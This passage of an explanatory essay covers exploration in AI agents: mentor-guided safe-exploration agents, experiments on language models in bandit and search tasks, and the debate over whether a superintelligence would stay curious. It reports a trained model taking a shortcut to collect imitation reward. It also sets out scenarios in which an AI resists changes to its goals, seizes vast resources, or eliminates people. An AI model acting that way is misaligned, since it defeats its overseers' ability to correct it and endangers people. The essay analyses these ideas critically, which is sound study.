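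In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked why the paper's conclusion called for more theory about "parenting" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that the simplest form of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily in the right way. How much it explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, as dogmatic priors show. In the example with two buttons, a Bayes-optimal agent that assigns a 60 per cent probability to the red button giving a reward of 1 forever will press it immediately. Cohen therefore thought it sensible to have "parents" guide agents towards situations where learning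 is less dangerous.

Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the reader argued, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen agreed that an agent could follow the best policy for the true environment if it knew that policy, but said that with more realistic uncertainty, we must either forgo some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies, or destroy ourselves. The objection does limit what the theorem shows, because an agent doesn't need to try a fatal action if it can rule out the worlds in which that action is rewarding. However, it needs reliable knowledge to rule them out.

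### Mentee

Cohen advised having a person or another trusted party do the exploring. Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, normally acts as AIXI would but explores by letting a mentor choose its action.

Like Inq, Mentee decides when to explore by estimating how much it would learn, but it counts information about the mentor's policy as well as about its environment. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information it expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. Its probability of deferring at the current step is

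$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Stretches of one step contribute at most 1/2 to this probability, stretches of two steps 1/6, stretches of three steps 1/12 and so on, for a total of 1. With $\eta=0.1$, a single step that should bring 1 bit of information contributes 5 per cent.

Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Its predictions about the mentor's policy also become accurate. If its horizon doesn't keep growing, its value eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor could achieve from the same position.

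Inq seeks out the most informative plan, whatever it involves, but Mentee's exploration is limited to what the mentor would do. If the mentor always presses green, Mentee never presses red to explore, though it may still press red because it expects a high reward. It updates its beliefs about the mentor and the environment separately, so it doesn't treat the mentor's avoidance of red as evidence that red is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter guarantee only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor.

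In experiments, Mentee navigated 10-by-10 grids where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

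The comparison favours Mentee because no other learner had access to the mentor's knowledge, but it does show why a cautious agent might need a mentor. Under the agents' prior, an unseen cell had a 1 in 4 chance of being a trap, so entering one had an expected loss of about 7.5 per step, while a reward dispenser gave a reward of 0.75 on average. An agent without a mentor that planned exactly with these odds would never leave its starting cell.

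Mentee's guarantee still measures its performance from whatever state it has reached, so a fatal mistake of its own wouldn't count against it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure that compares agent and mentor from the same starting state. Its agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. The agent's regret and number of requests both grow more slowly than the time $T$. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret bound grows roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is $T^{0.75}$ for one number but about $T^{0.95}$ for ten, so the agent may learn very slowly in a complicated world.

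### An agent that learns to fear novelty

Another approach is to make the agent itself avoid anything new. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent that, with a probability as high as its designers choose, never causes an unprecedented event of a given complexity.

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen described a Bayesian version, the Golden Handcuffs agent. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of $-L$ for some large $L$. As the agent collects steady high rewards, it becomes confident that its usual behaviour won't lead to $-L$, but it can't be as confident about actions it has never tried. Suppose $L = 999$ and a new action has a probability $q$ of leading to a reward of $-999$ forever, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 forever. Its expected reward per step is $1-1000q$, so an agent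 that already gets 0.9 per step rejects it if $q$ is above 0.01 per cent.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. In this example, that happens once the probability of permanent disaster reaches 0.2 per cent. If $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description until a mentor has caused one like it. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the description. Under a dogmatic prior, the expectation of disaster can keep an agent on a bad policy forever, but here the mentors can still show the agent better ones.

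The agent explores only by handing control to mentors at random. At step $t$, it starts such an episode with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each episode lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, these episodes take up about 70 per cent of its time around the millionth step, 26 per cent around the billionth and 4 per cent around the trillionth. The share tends to zero, and the agent is expected to call on mentors for safety only a finite number of times.

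Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any small constant $\varepsilon$. Regret here is the number of steps among the first $T$ on which the agent's value is at least $\varepsilon$ below the mentor's from the same position. The share of such steps therefore tends to zero as $T$ grows.

An agent that avoids novelty also misses good discoveries, because it can't tell beneficial new events from harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may never achieve a result that requires abilities no mentor has. More adventurous mentors could extend what the agent is willing to do, but they would then take the risks themselves.

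## How trained AI systems explore, 2020–2026

The agents in the theorems follow formulas that a person wrote. Current AI systems get their behaviour from training, which repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network to raise its reward or improve its predictions. No rule specifies when the network should explore. The theorems can still describe such a system, because some kinds of training push a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy.

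### How training can produce a Bayes-optimal agent

Suppose a network with a memory plays a great many short bandit games. Each game has new success rates $\theta$, drawn at random from a distribution $p$. The network's weights $w$ stay fixed during a game, so it can adapt to the new arms only by remembering results. Between games, training changes the weights to raise the average discounted reward,

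$$J(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \theta, w\Big].$$

A Bayes-optimal agent with $p$ as its prior maximises this same quantity. So if training finds the best possible policy, the network plays as well as that agent, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. This kind of training is called meta-learning.

Such a network would also learn when to stop exploring. In the earlier example with a safe arm and a risky arm, training with a discount factor of 0.9 would favour the Bayes-optimal rule of quitting the risky arm after two net failures. The network would follow the same rule in other settings, because its training problems act as its prior. If 90 per cent of risky arms were good instead of half, it would still quit after the second net failure, although the best rule would be to wait for the third.

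In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all lasting 20 steps. They trained ten networks on each task and compared them with the known optimal solution, which for the bandits meant following Gittins indices. The trained networks performed almost exactly as well as the optimal agents. They also trained another network to translate between the internal states of the trained and optimal agents. They could recover the optimal agent's state and choices almost perfectly from a trained network's memory. The reverse translation worked less well, probably because the trained networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of successes and failures.

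The bandit comparison measured only reward, which can be nearly the same whether or not an agent keeps exploring, so the match is weak evidence of whether the networks would ever return to a neglected arm. The tasks were also simple enough to have known solutions. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in harder tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not reach it. Meta-learning also does not have to aim at Bayes-optimality. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and produced agents that act differently when they detect that they lack knowledge.

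Language models, which are trained to predict text, fit the theory less closely. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers typically use the trained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The resulting agent repeats what earned reward and, unlike AIXI, doesn't use its predictions to plan ahead. Reinforcement learning comes closer to meta-learning when it covers many related tasks. In *LatentGym* (2026), models trained across related games generally explored better than models trained on single tasks. The advantage was 20 to 62 per cent in the word-guessing game Hangman, but in Word Ladder the difference was under 4 per cent in either direction.

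### Language models in bandit problems

In a typical experiment, a language model reads a description of the problem and the results so far, then names the next arm. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way. The main problem had five arms, one with a success rate of 60 per cent and four with 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of 20 runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with a plain prompt tried the best arm a few times and then abandoned it. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, instructions to reason in writing, and a summary of each arm's results in place of the raw list.

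Later experiments measured failure the same way, as the share of runs in which the model never chose the best arm during the second half. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, and *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on five-armed bandits before and after extra training. The table compares the models with UCB and with a greedy rule that always picks the arm with the best average so far.

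| Model | Rounds | Runs | Never chose the best arm in the second half | Greedy rule | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 100 | 10 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 200 | 40 | 3% | 47% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 20 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before extra training | 300 | 64 | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to match UCB | 300 | 64 | 9% | 25% | 5% |

After 500 rounds, Llama's regret was 90 successes, compared with 49 for the greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, and 18 for UCB. Raising the model's temperature to 1.5, which makes its choice of words more random, ended the abandonment and cut regret to 35. Gurjar and colleagues propose having the model list several different actions and then drawing one at random, with a growing preference for those the model rates as likely. This also ended the abandonment and cut regret to 29.

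A model can score zero in the table and still explore poorly. Before its extra training, Qwen never abandoned the best arm, but it earned less than the greedy rule because it continued to pull poor arms often. Short experiments can also hide poor exploration. GPT-4 with the plain prompt abandoned the best arm in half of its runs, yet its median reward was higher than Thompson sampling's over 100 rounds, before falling well behind over 500.

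More recent models still settle too early in some settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents assigned each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents. Across 30 runs, they usually settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and never reconsidered.

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that the names of the arms can matter more than the rewards. Their three arms gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25 every time, so pulling each arm once was enough to find the best. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB. When the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 71 and 90 per cent of the maximum possible. OLMo's regret reached 100 per cent in one setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB whatever the names, but its regret reached 56 per cent in a task about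 recommending clothes. Each condition had only ten runs.

An agent that is almost sure that "Highest" means highest has no reason to try the other two arms after receiving 25. Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, it could be choosing optimally given a belief that its choices never test. We can't tell from the models' choices alone whether they held such a belief or reasoned badly. The models also switched arms more readily when the three rewards were −25, −50 and −75, although the gaps were the same. A belief that positive rewards are good and negative ones are bad would also explain this.

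### A model that learned to stop

Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen each time it picked the arm that UCB would have picked. Training raised the model's average reward per round from 0.79 to 1.05, slightly above UCB's 1.04. But the model also began to abandon the best arm, doing so in six of 64 runs.

The model's written reasoning explains how. In 98 per cent of cases it used a formula resembling

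$$\hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_a+1)}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $N_a$ the number of times the model has pulled it and $C$ a constant. UCB has the logarithm of the total number of rounds in the numerator instead. In the model's version, the index depends only on the arm's own results, like a Gittins index. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and an arm paid 0.2 on its only pull. The model's formula gives it an index of 0.62 forever, while UCB's index for it reaches 1.39 by round 300.

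Training rewarded this model only for copying UCB, not for maximising discounted reward, which could also have led it to such a rule. Chen and colleagues think it found a shortcut. Late in a game, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, so a model that does the same collects most of the reward for imitation. The model also made frequent arithmetic errors, and when it departed from its own formula it usually chose the arm with the best average. Its behaviour therefore resembles that of an optimal discounting agent but has a different cause.

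### Loss of variety during reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This can reduce the entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of their variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 45 per cent of attempts, by a rarer method in 5 per cent, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the common one nine times as often, so the gap between them grows. Once the rarer method has almost vanished from the model's attempts, training has almost no examples of it to reinforce.

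Qwen's reasoning narrowed in this way during training. Early on, the model sometimes wrote the correct UCB formula but miscalculated the result. By the end, 98 per cent of its explanations used the altered formula.

One remedy applies the idea behind UCB to training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given. Final answers are much easier to count than chains of reasoning, because a vast number of chains lead to a few answers. If what the model learns from one chain carries over to others with the same answer, the regret bound depends on the number of answers rather than the number of chains. Without such an assumption, the problem can be as hard as if every chain were a separate arm.

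A Bayes-optimal agent decides whether to stop exploring by estimating what another test is worth. A trained model loses variety without any such estimate, as training changes its weights over thousands of problems, and it can lose a method that works well. A model that has lost variety may still explore within a task. For example, one that always did the UCB calculation correctly would use the same method every time and still return to every arm.

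### Search tasks and games without instructions

In a bandit, an agent may be right to stop exploring. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which only the best result found counts, so repeating a good choice gains nothing. In one task, a model explores a tree with hidden rewards. Some branches offer high rewards early and then barely improve, while others start low and end much higher. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the maximum reward, while a search rule of a few lines reached 94 per cent.

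The researchers also split the same total number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. This can't help an ideal searcher, which could make all the same queries in one run and learn from each. Splitting the queries consistently helped the language models, so their early commitment in a single run was a mistake, not optimal stopping.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests exploration in small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the player's number of moves with the number people need, so every unnecessary test lowers the score but thinking does not. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent as of March 2026.

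Such a low score could come from poor exploration or from failing to work out the rules, the goal or a plan. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) suggests that poor exploration was a large part of the problem in an early version of the benchmark. A program that kept a map of the states it had seen and the actions it had tried did much better than the leading language models. However, the 25 public games may be a weak test. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that trivial strategies, such as repeating one action, work on all of them. The designers had checked that a million steps of random play couldn't beat any level after the first, so Liew's result may apply mainly to opening levels.

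### Poor inference or a good reason to stop

Trying few options isn't a mistake in itself. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 rounds on bandits with 10 or 20 arms. With 10 arms, the largest model tried 65 per cent of them, and with 20 it tried 45 per cent, or nine arms. Nine may be plenty, since an agent with 50 rounds would need to try only about seven in the earlier example with infinitely many arms. The models' regret, which stayed well above UCB's, is stronger evidence of a mistake.

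Schmied and colleagues trace part of the problem to models failing to act on what they know. The models' reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in 64 per cent of those cases they still chose the action with the best results so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced this failure and made them explore more, whereas it made Qwen explore less. Before training, Gemma tried too few arms and Qwen spread its pulls too widely, so the effect of training depends on how the model already explores as well as on what is rewarded.

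*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that 92 per cent of reasoning models' reasoning records mentioned exploration. On two of three measures, however, the amount of exploration they proposed was uncorrelated with the novelty of the models' choices. Adding a tool that estimated uncertainty made all three correlations positive. The models' reasoning was directed at exploration, but they could not identify which options were unfamiliar. Even with the tool, their choices performed worse than the tool's recommendations.

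A more direct test would measure what an agent believes and check whether its action suits that belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this by splitting an agent's expected loss into the loss from acting against its estimated beliefs and the loss that perfect information would remove. So far the method covers only a simple grid that the agent can see in full, where it has nothing to explore.

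### What these failures say about stronger agents

Failures of inference should become rarer as models improve. GPT-4 explored well once it had a summary of its results, and Gemini ignored most of the misleading names that trapped weaker models. A model's failure to keep track of five averages is not evidence of how an agent that can track them would explore. The newest language models are also more capable than most of those tested in these experiments.

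Better inference doesn't remove the reason an optimal agent stops exploring, since a Gittins agent already makes no inference errors. If training brought a far more capable system close to Bayes-optimality, it could abandon good options and not return to them for as long as it ran. How soon it did so would depend on the problems it had trained on and how far ahead its training had rewarded it for looking. For example, training on games of 20 or 50 rounds doesn't reward a network for preparing for the millionth round.

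A short experiment also cannot establish that an agent has stopped exploring for good. UCB eventually returns to every arm, but in three of Chen and colleagues' 64 runs it never chose the best arm in the last 150 rounds. They could tell that Qwen's rule was different only because the model wrote down its formula.

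## Whether a mature superintelligence would stay curious, 2009–2026

The language models in those experiments often stopped exploring by mistake. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would presumably make few such mistakes. Once it had matured, with advanced technology and vast resources, it might keep investigating the world, or it might find a method that worked and repeat it indefinitely. Writers on AI have argued about this since at least 2009, mostly without using the theorems.

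### The case that inquiry dwindles

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that an ideal agent could explore without getting bored or wanting new things to learn for their own sake. It rejects the common inference that every rational agent will sometimes tire of exploiting and go exploring because it faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution gave people boredom because it was useful, and people now want a steady supply of new things to learn for its own sake.

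Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it devotes a lot of resources to finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. It always uses the best method it has found so far. As further thought brings smaller and smaller improvements, it thinks less and makes more paperclips, using the same method over and over.

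*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the argument that curiosity is not a convergent trait, meaning one that minds with very different goals would all tend to acquire. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any effective mind has to investigate what it doesn't understand, but deny that it has to enjoy doing so, because it can estimate the value of information instead.

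They consider the objection that nobody can plan for some discoveries. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity might find treasure, although no calculation would have recommended digging. They reply that human instincts about what to investigate reflect what proved useful in the past. A mind without those instincts could study the same cases, learn that information can be useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort to look for it. It might always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured ground only when that took little effort. It might also choose better than people do, since students often find the mathematics of lightning dull even though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

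Yudkowsky and Soares's main illustration is an AI that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by how good it tastes. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, until the expected improvement from another recipe was infinitesimal. It would then turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the same galaxy would be enough to research every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

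Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so a billionth of the agent's resources would support vastly more research than humanity has ever done. Although the agent would never value discovery for its own sake, it would seem extraordinarily inquisitive for the first million years, and after that it would never try anything new.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a forum post, makes a similar distinction. People use "curiosity" for a pleasure they value for its own sake, for the drive that evolution gave them, and for the behaviour that helps them figure out the world. A capable AI needs the behaviour but could have it without the drive or the pleasure.

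### Drives left over from training

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do, rather than always calculating what information is worth. An AI that earned rewards for random exploration early in training might develop instincts about what to investigate, though these would probably be unlike human curiosity. They suggest that an AI with such instincts might replace them with a more efficient calculation, given the chance.

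That suggestion works only if the AI regards the drive as a tool. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake would have the same reason to keep wanting them. In a footnote, they allow for this by limiting the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't otherwise prefer an emotional way of doing things.

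Two readers of the forum post disagree about how likely such drives are. One expects them by default, because a system that is still learning can't plan its investigations as a superintelligence can, and an extra reward for curiosity helps it improve through free play. The other argues that training produces curiosity only where curiosity raises reward, which requires an unpredictable but learnable world, a memory, and a life long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but developers can copy a trained network into every new robot, so robots may need to play much less.

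The second reader is arguing about what a system needs, and the first about what training might leave in it. A drive that helped early in training could persist after it stopped being useful, as human tastes for sugar and fat have.

### The case for endless novelty

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the paperclip example proves too little. An efficient search of a mostly unexplored space avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, which is how a bored agent behaves. The paperclip maximiser stops searching because it has nothing useful left to find. The reader concluded that boredom is useful to any agent with plenty left to explore, whatever its goal.

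Yudkowsky also expects a lot of searching at the start, so the two differ mainly over how soon the useful discoveries run out. They may never run out, because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt, and an agent that kept meeting such questions would always have some left to answer. But it would have a reason to work on one only if the answer might help it make more paperclips than it could by using the same resources elsewhere.

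Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, that a system has to be open-ended to go beyond human knowledge. They call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if it keeps producing things, such as designs, proofs or strategies, that the observer can't yet predict but can learn from.

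This is a strong argument about how an AI could become superhuman, but a weaker one about what it would do afterwards, because the definition of open-endedness depends on the observer. If people took centuries to understand the products of a method the AI had settled on long before, the AI would look open-ended to them throughout that time, even though it might have nothing left to learn from its own work.

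### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk wants to use lasting curiosity to make AI safe. In July 2023, while presenting the new AI company xAI, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thinks such an AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that aims to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. It will also want to understand what becomes of humanity. In his view, eliminating people would allow only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all of them alike, and would destroy what the AI could have learned from humanity's future. Musk called these outcomes probable, not certain, and did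 not expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of an October podcast, he still names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for aligning AI.

The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter avoids traps that would end its learning, as long as it can still learn more elsewhere. Wiping out a civilisation would make its future unobservable, so a curious agent has some reason not to do it.

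Patel pointed out during the interview that people also try to understand the universe, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have at least created protected areas for them. Patel then asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever else it could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that extra copies of one robot would add little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that the AI could make its robots different. He adds that understanding the universe and observing interesting things are separate goals, and that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could most easily be sure of the answer if humanity went nowhere.

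Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. Curiosity also runs out, as when scientists built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and returned to other experiments once they knew. Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, study simulations instead of living people, and eventually move on to something else.

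Such an agent's behaviour depends on what it counts as knowledge. If it wants to know the general laws of human behaviour and its prior has finite entropy, it can expect only a limited amount of information from us, however long it watches. If it wants to know every particular event, it will always learn something new from watching people, but it would also learn something new from watching a screen of random pixels. Alexander likewise objects that an AI that used a formal measure of complexity to judge what is interesting might prefer random noise to humans. Musk's plan needs a form of curiosity that people can hold indefinitely and that random noise doesn't satisfy equally well, and none of the formal definitions covered earlier has both properties.

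Developers would also have to instil that exact form of curiosity. Alexander argues that reinforcement learning can't do this reliably, because many different goals produce the same curious-looking behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore Guatemala and the moons of Neptune while it was weak, then empty the solar system once it could, so that no atom's position there remained unknown. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, cites xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence of this difficulty. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims. They add that even an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

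Almost all these objections would apply even if the AI stayed curious forever, because they concern what it would be curious about and how it would treat the things it studied.

### An agent that is never quite sure

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes how an AI could keep investigating forever without valuing novelty or having endless options to explore. Suppose it has to make a million paperclips and appears to have made them. A sensible Bayesian agent never assigns zero probability to having failed, because its senses or memory could be wrong. If it has no other use for its resources, even a tiny reduction in that probability is worth having. It may therefore keep recounting the paperclips and build more computers to look for ways it could have gone wrong.

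This is close to Good's theorem about free information. The checks use up nothing the agent values, so it has no reason to stop. If each check used up even a little of something it values, it would eventually stop. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, and each recount finds and repairs 90 per cent of any remaining failures. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and so on. If the agent values what each recount uses up as much as a one in a billion chance of success, it makes six recounts and then stops.

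A limited goal can therefore lead to more checking than an unlimited one. The agent with a million paperclips has nothing more useful to do than check its work, while the cheesecake eater gives up cheesecake whenever it checks something. Bostrom's argument also implies that the paperclip agent would keep looking for evidence about whether it has met its goal, but would have no reason to study anything unrelated.

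### Discounting

The cheesecake eater values every cheesecake equally, no matter when it eats it. If it discounted the future, the incomplete-learning theorems for independent options and noisy results would apply. These theorems support the prediction that inquiry ends, but they also imply that the agent might eat the second-best cheesecake forever.

If an agent does not discount future rewards, a finite supply of matter acts like a fixed number of rounds. A galaxy like ours contains very roughly $10^{41}$ kilograms of ordinary matter, so a billion of them would make about $10^{50}$ one-kilogram cheesecakes. Suppose one recipe succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. By the Lai–Robbins formula, the agent would make about $49 \ln 10^{50}$, or 5,600, cheesecakes with the worse recipe. It can make its chance of choosing wrongly extremely small while using almost none of its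 resources on testing.

An agent keeps exploring forever, though less and less often, only if it has an endless future and must do well in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has finite matter and aims only to do well on average according to its own beliefs.

However, an agent can be very close to optimal and still never stop exploring, in line with Easley and Kiefer's theorem, so the concession about messy drives matters more than it seems to. If the cheesecake eater had a slight taste for discovery, worth more to it than a billionth of its cheesecake, it would reserve a second galaxy for research that had no other use. Almost all of its behaviour would still be repetitive, but its research would continue on an enormous scale.

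### An open mind

Orseau's theorem shows that an agent can stop exploring too soon even if it never rules anything out. AIXI does so in some computable worlds, though it rules out none of them in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they write that their agent would have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Suppose a test uses up one galaxy and, if it succeeds, doubles what the agent can make from all the others. The test is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about one in a billion. If the chance is one in a trillion, the agent would run the test only if it could find a version that used about a thousandth of a galaxy or less.

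A dogmatic prior could make the agent stop exploring much sooner by leading it to expect disaster from any departure from its usual behaviour. A superintelligence that had learned from a whole civilisation's records would have evidence against many of these expected disasters, but records of familiar actions can't rule out a danger that exists only for unfamiliar ones.

Openness favours lasting inquiry more clearly if the agent wants information for its own sake. If its prior has infinite entropy, the total information it expects to gain may have no limit. An agent that wants cheesecake has no comparable reason to keep inquiring, since knowledge that can't improve a cheesecake is worthless to it.

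### How rare the best options are

The earlier example with infinitely many arms helps to test the figure of one galaxy in a billion. There, an agent with $T$ rounds tries about $\sqrt{T}$ arms, because the payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best recipes may be much rarer than that. Suppose the chance that a new recipe comes within a distance $x$ of perfection is $x^k$, where a higher $k$ makes near-perfect recipes rarer. An agent that balances the cost of searching against the loss from settling too early then tries about

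$$\left(\frac{T}{k}\right)^{k/(k+1)}$$

recipes. The table applies this to $10^{50}$ cheesecakes.

| Chance that a new recipe is within $x$ of perfect | Recipes tried | Share of all cheesecakes |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $10^{25}$ | 1 in $10^{25}$ |
| $x^2$ | $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ | about 1 in $10^{17}$ |
| $x^5$ | $1.2 \times 10^{41}$ | about 1 in a billion |

In the first row, the search uses less than twice the mass of the Earth. In the last, it uses slightly more than one galaxy, almost exactly Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. Their estimate is therefore reasonable if excellent recipes are very rare, but far too high otherwise. In every row, an agent with more matter would try more recipes but use a smaller share of its matter on them.

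The opposing view is stronger if quality has no upper limit. Suppose the chance that a new recipe is better than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. The best of $n$ recipes then improves in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ on average, so the total value of trying $n$ recipes and using the best one the remaining $T-n$ times is proportional to $(T-n)\sqrt{n}$. This is highest when $n$ is a third of $T$, so the agent should devote a third of its resources to research, however much it has.

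Whether research keeps a large share of resources depends on whether there is a best possible method. Many practical goals must have one, or something close to it. No engine can get more work from its fuel than the energy the fuel contains, and a kilogram of steel can make only a limited number of paperclips of a given size. A goal such as writing ever better novels might have no such limit, but neither example in the argument that research would dwindle has that kind of goal.

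### Rivals

The laws of physics don't change, as far as anyone knows, so a lone superintelligence could learn them once. But a superintelligence whose competitors keep inventing things may need to devote a permanent share of its resources to finding out what they are doing and what would work against them. Similarly, in the earlier example, an arm that switched about once in a thousand rounds was worth testing in 0.9 per cent of rounds forever. Competition doesn't arise in the cheesecake example, because one agent has everything.

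This effect has limits. Tests aren't worthwhile if the rivals change so quickly that each result is out of date before the agent can use it. That could be a serious problem over long distances, since news from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive. Rivals may also stop changing. If they all reached the limits of technology, they would be like two computers that play a seven-piece chess ending from a complete table of perfect moves and learn nothing about the ending by trying a new one.

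Information can also harm an agent in a contest, because Good's theorem fails when an agent's actions affect what it is uncertain about. A rival that knows an agent will investigate every anomaly can create anomalies to waste the agent's time. The restless-bandit results support lasting inquiry against rivals only as far as the rivals behave like a changing environment that doesn't respond to being watched.

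### Thinking instead of trying

Yudkowsky observed in 2009 that an advanced agent might explore mostly by thinking, which takes fewer resources than trying things out. The theorems don't cover this well because they assume an agent that already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't learn anything by thinking further. A real superintelligence would have limited computing power and would have to decide which questions to use it on.

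Incomplete learning happens mainly because an agent's favourite option gives it no information about the others. Thinking can weaken this cause. If a simulation can show how a neglected option would perform, the agent can correct its mistake without using that option. But simulation can't replace missing evidence. In Orseau's proof, the two worlds $\mu$ and $\nu$ agree on everything AIXI has seen, so AIXI couldn't work out which one it was in, however long it thought.

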